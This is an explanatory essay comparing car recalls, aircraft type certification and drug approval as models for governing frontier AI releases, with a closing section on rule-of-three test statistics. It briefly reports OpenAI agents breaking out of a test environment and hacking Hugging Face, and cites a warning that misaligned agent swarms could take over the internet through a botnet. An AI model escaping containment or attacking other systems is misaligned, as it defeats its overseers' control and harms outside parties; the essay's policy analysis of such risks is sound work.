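# Car recalls, aircraft certification and drug approval as models for deciding when to release frontier AI

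## The argument that AI companies should hold back unsafe models as carmakers hold back unsafe cars

Cars, aircraft and medicines are useful products that can kill people when their makers get something wrong. Over the past century, governments, courts and manufacturers have worked out how to decide when such a product may go on sale, when its maker should hold it back, and what should happen once a dangerous one has been sold. In debates about releasing AI models, some people now cite carmakers to argue that AI companies need no new law, while others cite aircraft to argue that AI companies need a regulator who can stop them.

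A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company *releases* a model when it makes it available to customers or the public, not when it uses it in-house. A *defect* is a flaw in a product's design, manufacture or warnings that makes it unreasonably dangerous. Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that its product meets the safety rules and may sell it without prior approval, as carmakers do in the United States. Under *pre-market approval*, a regulator must approve the product based on evidence before it goes on sale, as with new drugs. In a *delivery hold*, a company keeps back finished products until it has checked or fixed a suspected fault. A *stop-sale* is an order to dealers to do the same. A *recall* is a formal duty or decision, because of a safety defect, to repair, replace or take back products already sold. *Product liability*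 is the law under which makers and sellers pay for injuries that defective products cause. Where that liability is *strict*, the injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

### Huang's case

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips train and run the largest AI models, is the best-known advocate of holding back unsafe models as carmakers hold back unsafe cars. He argued for this repeatedly in September 2026, telling companies, "If it's not ready, just hold it back" (Betz, *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*, 2026). At Dreamforce, a conference of the software company Salesforce, he said that no new laws were needed because market forces already press companies not to ship unsafe products (Stanciuc, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, 2026). He added that a company that feels it is losing control should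 pause and fix the problem; Сизов's *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (2026) gives the passage at length in Ukrainian. The same week, at a meeting on AI that King Charles convened in Scotland, Huang urged lawmakers to regulate products and not to treat AI like social media (Stanciuc, *Regulate the products*, 2026).

Jensen Huang made the car comparison in a long interview with Ezra Klein, a New York Times podcast host, which the newspaper published on September 23. *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026), a condensed account of the interview in Chinese, paraphrases him as saying that a car company that knows its next car is unsafe has both the ability and the responsibility not to launch it, and that an AI company is in the same position. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) quotes his general rule in the original English: "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product."

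Huang thinks that companies already have strong legal reasons to follow this rule. In a CBS interview that month, the interviewer asked why AI should not have its own version of the Food and Drug Administration or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Huang replied that governments should enforce existing laws before writing new ones, and asked what exactly was missing, according to 小金牙 (2026), in *黄仁勋专访火力全开*. He named the laws on cybersecurity and unauthorised access, liability for damages, product liability, and the service levels that companies promise to customers. To Klein he added possible criminal liability. He also wants AI developed "as fast as we can", according to the headline of CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* (2026), though in the full interview he ruled out speed that sacrifices safety.

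The argument also has an engineering side. Huang told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, which means checking that a design does what it should, and 20% into design. He said most AI labs put 80% into capability. He expects that balance to flip, and he thinks the computing power labs use for evaluation could grow tenfold. These are round numbers from a conversation, and the one about the labs is an outsider's estimate, but the direction seems right. A chip designer, however, can check a chip against a written specification, and nobody has written one for everything a general-purpose model might do once it can run code and use the web. Without such a specification, moving engineers into verification will help less.

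### Amodei's aircraft

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, had used similar examples in June 2026 and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the best analogy for AI at its current stage is to cars, airplanes or drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill large numbers of people if badly designed or operated. He therefore wants rules modeled on the FAA's.

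Amodei proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party for any model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three risks. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei would limit this power to those four risks and add protections against political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to protect their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and report safety incidents promptly.

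Both men treat AI as a dangerous product, but they disagree about who decides whether to release a model. Huang leaves the decision to the company and lets a court punish it afterwards if it chose badly. Amodei wants an outside tester and then a government to decide before customers get the model. Amodei's proposal is also a fair answer to Huang's question about what is missing, since the laws Huang lists mostly apply after the damage is done.

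Huang and Amodei disagree less than they appear to in the speeches. Huang told Klein that he supports third-party safety auditors, which he compared to the independent auditors of finance. He did not go as far as supporting an examiner who could halt a model the way an aviation examiner can ground an aircraft. Amodei does not expect the aircraft comparison to last. He wrote that the most powerful systems may come to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and would then need more aggressive measures.

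### Whether competition leaves a company free to wait

Klein's main counter-evidence was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement that employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026. On his weblog, Willison puts the number of signatures at 1,324. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The signatories wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing that development.

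Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called the problem by its usual name, a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Suppose two labs would both rather slow down together than race. A lab that slows while its rival races loses customers and gains little safety, because the rival releases its model anyway. If the rival slows, the lab can take the market by racing. Each lab therefore races, even if its staff sincerely want everyone to slow down.

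Huang disagrees. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) quotes him telling Klein, "These are companies with agency." He also said he could not believe that the American public was pushing them to launch untested products. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had made the same point in response to the letter, saying "They could just stop," according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

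AI companies could hold back unsafe models. But the signatories had complained of pressure from rivals, and Huang answered a complaint about pressure from the public. A prisoner's dilemma depends on what each party would lose by cooperating alone, so it can arise even when all of them are able to cooperate. Carmakers have rivals too, but the comparison is imperfect because a carmaker that waits keeps its own unsafe cars off the road whatever its rivals do. A lab that waits because it fears a model escaping human control removes much less of the danger if another lab presses on.

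The two sides were also talking about different activities, since Huang's rule is about shipping and the signatories were worried about research inside the companies. Much of the interview was about an incident during such research, in which OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Klein pointed out that OpenAI had not released the system. Huang attributed the incident to two engineering problems, poor containment and a failure to tell the software which ways of reaching its goal were off limits. He said that a lab that understands such problems should fix them, and that if labs cannot contain their experiments at all, "we have to shut the labs down". The signatories had requested nothing that harsh. They wanted a way for companies to slow down together, a step between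 an ordinary engineering fix and closure that Huang's rule does not include.

He was suspicious of the request itself. According to Dina, he told Klein that it was new to him for the head of a company to want exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules before slowing down. On CBS, he said that such companies were really asking to escape existing law. He has a point about antitrust. Competitors who agree to slow down can look like a cartel, and Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face an antitrust suit over an agreement to slow development, according to TechSpot. The charge about product liability is weaker. *Pacing the Frontier* did not request any such exemption, and Amodei's June proposal would add to companies' existing duties.

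### Whether companies can judge themselves

Klein also doubted that the labs could police themselves. He asked what should happen if a company no longer controlled the technology it was building, and Huang promised that Nvidia would close in that case. Even if Huang would keep that promise, a company that has lost control may be the last to notice. Сизов points to a more ordinary problem, replying to Huang that even well-intentioned companies ship faulty products, including software, with consequences they did not foresee. A rule against selling products a company believes are unsafe does not stop it from selling products it wrongly believes are safe, except to the extent that fear of lawsuits makes it check more carefully.

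In a social-media post in October, Stefan (2026) objected that carmakers did not become safer by choice. It took decades of lawsuits and laws, and the companies "were dragged to be safer kicking and screaming". The post contains no evidence, and the objection applies more to Huang's Dreamforce speech, where he treated market forces as sufficient, than to the Klein interview, where he relied on liability. Still, Stefan identifies a real gap in Huang's argument. Huang cites carmakers' behaviour as a reason why AI needs no new statutes, but American carmakers who hold back a faulty car today do so under safety standards and recall duties that lawmakers wrote specifically for cars.

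Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar argument against Amodei. Anthropic has volunteered to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and Amodei cites the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that monitors without such backing end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the failed energy company Enron. The same objection applies to Huang's auditors if companies may choose whether to have them. But Karpf also gives Huang some support by citing the view of Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could do much more with its present powers to hold AI companies liable for harm.

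### What each side stands to gain

Nvidia earns more when AI companies build more. At the meeting in Scotland where Huang advised companies to hold back unready products, he also projected that chip sales would double. According to 董's *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, he told Klein that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to build and can bring in $40 to $50 billion a year in rent. Nvidia now develops its own AI systems, as Fortune (2026) noted in June, and it owns Hugging Face. When the CBS interviewer asked why anyone should trust him on safety, Huang said Nvidia loses value if the industry cannot deliver AI safely. That is plausible for a disaster that discredits the whole industry, but less so for harms that don't reduce demand for chips. In October he said he would stop supplying a customer who was building unsafe AI, though he would talk to the customer first, according to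 The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO says he would cut off buyers who build unsafe AI* (2026).

The labs have as much at stake. Karpf observes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Amodei, called for a slower pace, and that Amodei wants the government to require rivals to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. An agreed pace could also protect the leading companies from competitors behind them. The Next Web describes this last suspicion as "a charge, not a proven motive", and suspicions about Huang's motives deserve the same caution.

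### Six conditions for the car model

Holding back an unsafe car protects people because several other things are true of cars, though people rarely state them. The rule would work as well for AI models only if the same things were true of them.

1. The maker can recognise the defect. Engineers can agree on what a failed brake is. When Klein asked what a lab should do if it does not know how to align its model, Huang's answer was not to ship it. If he means that literally, it is a very strict rule, because a lab that can never be sure can never release anything.

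2. Tests can find the defect before the sale. A crash test is good evidence about other cars of the same design in the same sort of crash. Users will give a general-purpose model tasks that no tester tried.

3. An unsold unit is harmless. A faulty car in a locked factory yard injures nobody. OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems during a test, so AI has already failed this condition at least once.

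4. The maker can reach the units it has sold. Otherwise there is little use in *post-market surveillance*, the collection of reports and data on harm after a product goes on sale, or in *staged release*, which starts with a small or vetted group and widens access as evidence comes in. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it. Nobody can withdraw an *open-weight model*, whose parameters anyone can download, copy and run. Huang champions such models, and he told Klein that their share of use had risen from about 20% to about 70% since the start of the year. If he is right, makers have no way to recall most of what people now use.

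5. Someone can trace the harm to the product. A car crash leaves a wreck for investigators to examine. Some of the harm from AI may be *diffuse*, meaning that it spreads thinly over many people or acts through many causes, so that courts can pin few single cases on one product.

6. The maker can pay. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. TechSpot suggests that the frontier labs may themselves be worth hundreds of billions. Once the damage exceeds what a company owns, the threat of paying for still more of it gives the company no further reason to wait.

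## Who decides that a product may be sold

Huang's rule leaves the decision to sell with the maker. American law does much the same for cars, but it requires an official to agree before aircraft or medicines are sold. These systems differ in what the maker hands over, who reviews it, how long the review takes and what the reviewer may refuse. The AI proposals of late 2026 borrow from all of them.

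### Cars

Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the federal government writes safety standards and American carmakers certify that their own cars meet them. The maker runs the tests it thinks it needs, attaches a label to every car stating that it meets the standards, and starts selling. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which enforces the standards, buys some new cars and tests them itself. If a car fails, or has a safety defect that no standard covers, the agency can order a recall.

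Carmakers certify their own cars, but specific federal standards constrain them. One standard limits the forces on a dummy's head and chest in a crash at a set speed, so anyone with a crash laboratory can show that a maker certified a car that fails the standard. In 2026, there is no federal standard for checking an AI company's claim that its model is safe.

European countries use *type approval*, a form of pre-market approval. The maker sends an application and a technical file to the approval authority of one EU country. A laboratory that the authority has designated tests sample vehicles, and the authority grants or refuses a certificate for the whole type. A type certified in one EU country may be sold in all of them. The maker can get parts and systems approved while still developing the car, so approval adds far less time than it does for a drug.

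However, the maker pays the laboratory and can choose which country grants approval. Approving officials can see only what the tests reveal. In 2015 American regulators exposed Volkswagen diesels whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Those cars had European type approval. They also had certificates from the US Environmental Protection Agency, because American law does require prior approval for emissions.

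### Aircraft

An aircraft maker may not build and sell aircraft of a new design without a *type certificate*, the FAA's finding that the design meets federal safety rules. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes using the same process for AI, describes the steps. The maker consults the FAA about a design and then applies. The two sides work out a set of tests that would together show the aircraft to be safe, and the maker carries them out on prototypes, loading the structure on the ground and flying in a wide range of conditions. The FAA issues the certificate once it has verified the results. Certifying a wholly new type usually takes five to nine years, although much of the design work happens during that time.

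*Certified Safe* cites this process's record of two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010, with more than ten million flights a year. That record ended in January 2025, when a collision near Washington killed 67 people. The figure excludes deaths on foreign airlines in FAA-certified aircraft, and two such crashes are the best evidence of how the process can fail.

The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, so federal law lets it appoint the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking. Boeing, for example, pays these employees, but they act for the FAA when they approve a component. The arrangement makes sense because the people building a new flight-control system usually know the most about it, but it works only if they tell the FAA what it needs to know.

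### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing designed the 737 MAX as a new version of an airliner the FAA had first certified in 1967, so it could apply to amend the old certificate. It also wanted pilots who already flew the 737 to move to the MAX without simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

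During development, Boeing made the MCAS software more powerful. The early version acted only at high speed, but the later one also acted at low speed, such as soon after take-off, and could move the tail surface about four times as far. The FAA group that sets pilot training did not know about these changes when it agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017, and many of the pilots who flew it had never heard of MCAS.

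On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered the software on a Lion Air flight shortly after take-off from Jakarta. The crew fought it repeatedly, but the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In an analysis that December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA followed on March 13 and lifted its order 20 months later, on November 18, 2020.

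It is hard to say how much delegation was to blame for this. In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged. A maker can also deceive a regulator that does all its own checking. But investigators for the House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that some of Boeing's deputies had raised concerns inside the company without passing them on to the FAA. They also reported that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging. An international panel of regulators had found a year earlier that Boeing gave the FAA its information about MCAS in fragments, to groups that had little contact with each other. An engineer who had seen all of it might well have objected to a system that one bad sensor could set off.

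In December 2020, Congress passed a law that still lets the FAA delegate certification work to aircraft manufacturers' employees. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and gives the FAA more say over which employees may act on its behalf.

### Drugs

American lawmakers built the drug approval system in response to disasters. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a medicine for strep infections, after testing it only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring makers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. As *Certified Safe* recounts, a maker could go ahead if the FDA did not object within 60 days. The FDA could not demand proof that the drug worked.

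Thalidomide, a sedative, then caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which required evidence of effectiveness as well as safety and gave the FDA 180 days to decide on an application. Since then, a maker has needed the FDA's explicit approval and cannot sell a drug just because the agency has not objected. Evidence that a drug works also helps the FDA judge whether it is safe enough, because patients will reasonably accept side effects from an effective cancer treatment that they would not accept from a useless one.

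The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a study of whether the FDA's methods would suit AI, describes the agency's modern process. After laboratory and animal tests, the maker submits a plan for human trials, which the FDA must review before the trials begin. Phase 1 lasts several months and tests safety and dosage in fewer than 100 people. Phase 2 lasts up to two years and tests effectiveness and side effects in up to several hundred patients with the disease. Phase 3 lasts one to four years and studies effectiveness and adverse reactions in up to 3,000 volunteers. The FDA agrees in advance to each study's *endpoints*, the measured results that will count as success.

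The maker then submits all its results, and an FDA team has 6 to 10 months to approve or reject the drug. Rejections often come with a request for more evidence. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the whole pipeline.

Drug regulators review a product before it is tested on people, long before it can be sold, because a trial can itself hurt people. AI companies face no such review before internal experiments like the one that led to the Hugging Face hack.

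### What AI has in December 2026

Within hours of taking office again in January 2025, President Trump rescinded a Biden-era order that made frontier labs share safety test results with the government (Loesel, 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). On June 2, 2026, he partly restored the government's role with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, he directed the security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

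Under the order's voluntary framework, the government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer releases it to other trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) writes that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. According to an article in Lawfare, the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after phone calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. They worried, among other things, that a voluntary review could become licensing.

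As written, the AI order is weaker than the 1938 drug law, which gave the FDA 60 days and the power to refuse a drug. The order provides for up to 30 days and a benchmark for one kind of danger, and it rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The government's actions over the next few weeks gave reason to doubt that. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was "at the request of the US government". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission for a broad launch.

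In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The administration now determines what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Companies that might decline to take part have seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached the same view in June. In October, Conner added in Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the government still had not published the framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

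Conner is probably right about the effect on companies, although his evidence is two episodes within a month, one involving a company already fighting the administration in court. The arrangement is a poor form of licensing. A drug maker whose application fails can find out which endpoint it missed, but the public does not know what test, if any, GPT-5.6 had to pass. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more hopeful, describing the benchmark as scaffolding for a future mandatory regime, which would need some way to measure when a model has become dangerous.

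Companies have also promised to hire outside auditors. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories called it "morally binding", according to *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A White House task force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

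Boeing's deputies acted for an agency that could withhold a certificate, but an auditor under a voluntary accord has no approval to withhold. Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked them to make audits mandatory and independent.

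### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three serious proposals for frontier AI, and none has become law. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford, all three would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department set up evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles the rules for aircraft and drugs, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, which car regulation mainly relies on. It gives the government something like the car regulator's power to act against a defect that no standard covers.

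The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, goes furthest. Models would have to meet government standards. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. This reverses the FAA's arrangement with Boeing, in which company employees act for the government. It would also give AI something like the FDA's review before human trials, which neither Huang's rule nor the accord provides. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and his colleagues consider that far too slow for AI, and they seem right, given that GPT-5.6 went from preview to approval in 12 days.

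MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave testing to independent verification organisations. That could bring in expertise that the government lacks. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, they will have a reason to look for lenient ones. European carmakers could look for lenient approval authorities in the same way. After the Volkswagen scandal, the EU gave the European Commission power to check cars already on the market and to fine their makers. An AI regulator that relied on private verifiers would probably also need to repeat some of their tests.

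### Whether a general-purpose model can go through approval

Approval depends on a defined product, a defined use and agreed endpoints. A general-purpose model does not readily supply any of them.

Writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop give a made-up example of a product that supplies all three, a program that guides a robotic arm to a vein to take blood. Its developers run trials at 15 facilities with 50 patients each and aim to show 98 per cent accuracy. Everyone involved knows what the program is for and what counts as a failure. The definition of efficacy they use is similarly specific, since it concerns the probability of benefit to a defined population with a given medical problem. To test a general-purpose model the same way, someone would first have to specify which people it should benefit and in which tasks.

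It is also hard to define the product being approved, because a developer may change a model after release, connect it to new tools or let other companies build on it. The FDA faces a smaller version of this problem with medical software. It lets the maker agree a plan in advance for the changes it expects to make, and requires fresh approval only for a new use. In any industry, it is hard to decide how large a change should require a new review. The FAA, for example, approved Boeing's 737 MAX as an amendment to a certificate from 1967.

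Gene editing, like AI, has many uses, and the FDA does not approve it in general. Stein and Dunlop explain that developers must specify an intended use, and that the FDA allows human trials only in a few cases where other treatments are riskier or much less likely to succeed. Regulators could treat AI the same way, approving specific products such as a medical assistant or a trading program without regulating the underlying model. The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that the FDA's approach translates best to specific applications like these. For the underlying model, it sees "potentially intractable challenges", such as identifying all the possible harms in advance, and suggests looking instead to how financial regulators handle systemic risk.

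However, approving only the applications would miss many risks. If a model can help someone attack a power grid, the danger exists in every product built on it, and an attacker would not seek approval for that use. Stein and Dunlop therefore want regulators to approve the model itself, for risks that cut across uses, and existing agencies to review uses where the danger depends on the setting. They would begin with light approval requirements and strong transparency, then tighten the requirements as the regulator learns. The FDA developed in roughly this way, although moving from the 1938 law to the 1962 one took 24 years and a second disaster.

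Testing for particular dangers provides usable endpoints without requiring anyone to define a use. Amodei's proposal does this with its four risks. It is difficult to determine whether a model gives substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, but testers can at least agree on what would count as a bad result. *Certified Safe* proposes a full procedure based on the same idea. A company would need authorisation before training any model above a threshold of computing power. During training, the company and the regulator would draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each, and the company could release the model once it had passed them all.

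A certificate of this sort would mean less than a drug approval because it would show only that a model had passed tests for listed dangers. *Certified Safe* counts writing a comprehensive list of dangers, and devising reliable experiments to test for them, among the main obstacles to its scheme. The FDA can also weigh a drug's harm against its benefit to people with a particular disease, but there is no agreed way to weigh a model's usefulness to hundreds of millions of people against a small chance of a catastrophe. Lawmakers would probably have to set a limit on the risk instead.

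### The case for approval and the objections to it

The most practical reason for requiring approval is that it makes companies produce evidence. An enforcement agency that acts after a sale has to find the harm and prove it. Under premarket review, the maker has to prove its product safe before selling it, as the AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* points out. Stein and Dunlop add that a developer has much more reason to give good safety information to a regulator who can stop the product. Approval would also ease the prisoner's dilemma that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* complained of, at least among companies under the same law, because no lab would lose customers by waiting for a test that its rivals also had to pass. Only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the regulator would have few to watch.

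The obvious objection to requiring approval before sale is delay. If an AI model took as long to reach the market as a drug, it would be obsolete before anyone could buy it, and people can die waiting for a useful product. But much of a drug's development time is spent on human trials, while testers can run a model through many thousands of tasks in a day. A short review is therefore possible if testers already know what they are looking for, but they would need longer to discover a danger that nobody had thought of.

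Amodei argues in his essay that the FDA should be less strict with medicines that AI helps to discover, because he expects more new drug candidates than the current system can handle. He defends stricter rules for AI itself by saying that its dangers are new and arrive quickly. But a regulator of AI models would have to keep up with the same acceleration that he expects to overwhelm the FDA.

The cost of approval also favours large companies. Stein and Dunlop note that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which can leave a market to a few firms. This matters less at the frontier, where the most capable models already cost more than $100 million to train in 2024, according to *Certified Safe*. The cost would matter a great deal if the threshold were wrong. Computing power is a rough guide to danger, so a rule based on it could burden a small developer's harmless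 model while missing a dangerous one that took less computing to train.

A regulator can also be *captured*, meaning that it comes to serve the industry it oversees. About half of the FDA's budget of around $8 billion in 2023 came from mandatory industry fees. Stein and Dunlop report that around a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest, though they take that figure from a 2008 article. The consultancy McKinsey advised the FDA on opioids while opioid makers were paying it to help them sell the drugs. An AI regulator would start out even more dependent on industry, because so much of the expertise is inside the labs. Stein and Dunlop propose that companies pay compulsory fees to the regulator, which would then choose and pay the outside evaluators. This would remove the evaluators' reason to please the companies, but the regulator would still need engineers who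 understand the model.

Regulatory capture can begin before a regulator exists. In October Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that went further, including testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Whatever Anthropic's motives, lawmakers who let a company draft the rules for its own product should expect rules that the company finds acceptable.

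The government could also misuse the power to block releases. Conner imagines an administration that makes the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access to new models before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Or a president might delay one company's model but allow the release of one from a rival in which his family has invested. Conner still thinks the government may need a temporary power to stop a release, and he wants Congress to write it into law with mandatory disclosure and court review. If Congress does nothing, companies will still have to ask the White House before a major release, under rules that the public cannot read.

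## How much testing shows that a product is safe enough

A company, auditor or government deciding on a release has to judge how strongly a clean set of test results shows that the product is safe. Statisticians have a formula for the simplest case, in which nothing went wrong, and its results are less reassuring than most people expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* clean trials a tester cannot conclude that *p* is zero, because a product with a small *p* would often pass too. The tester can only rule out values of *p* so high that a clean record would have been a fluke. If a fluke means anything with less than a 5% chance, the highest value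 the tester cannot rule out is the one for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without losing a patient may still have a true death rate of up to 3%. Testers can also use the rule to decide how many trials to run. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, for example, takes 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to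 about 6.3/*n*.

### Self-driving cars

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its driverless cars were no deadlier, a developer would need them to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. At the mileage of an ordinary American car, the same fleet would take about 200 years.

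Even a good car could easily fail the test. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver would be involved in about three deaths over 275 million miles, so it would have only a 5% chance of finishing with none. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to be about 13 times safer than a human driver. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the car's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

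When the RAND report came out, no developer had logged much more than a million autonomous miles. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) gives its pace as about 50 million miles a quarter, so it must have passed 275 million in July.

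At least two people died in 2025 in crashes that involved a driverless Waymo, although in both cases another vehicle ran into the Waymo. If those were the only two deaths in 271 million miles, the rule gives an upper bound of about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, twice the human average. Excluding them lowers the bound to about 1.1, but a fair comparison would then also exclude the deaths that human drivers did not cause. The count of deaths alone is still not enough evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

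The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer. That implies about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025, a difference far too large to be luck. For crashes with serious injuries or worse, Waymo reports a 95% reduction, up from the 85% its researchers reported in 2025 after 56.7 million miles. It is reasonable to infer that deaths have fallen too, since most of what prevents a serious injury also prevents a death. But that inference could be wrong if the software has a rare and deadly fault unrelated to the crashes it avoids.

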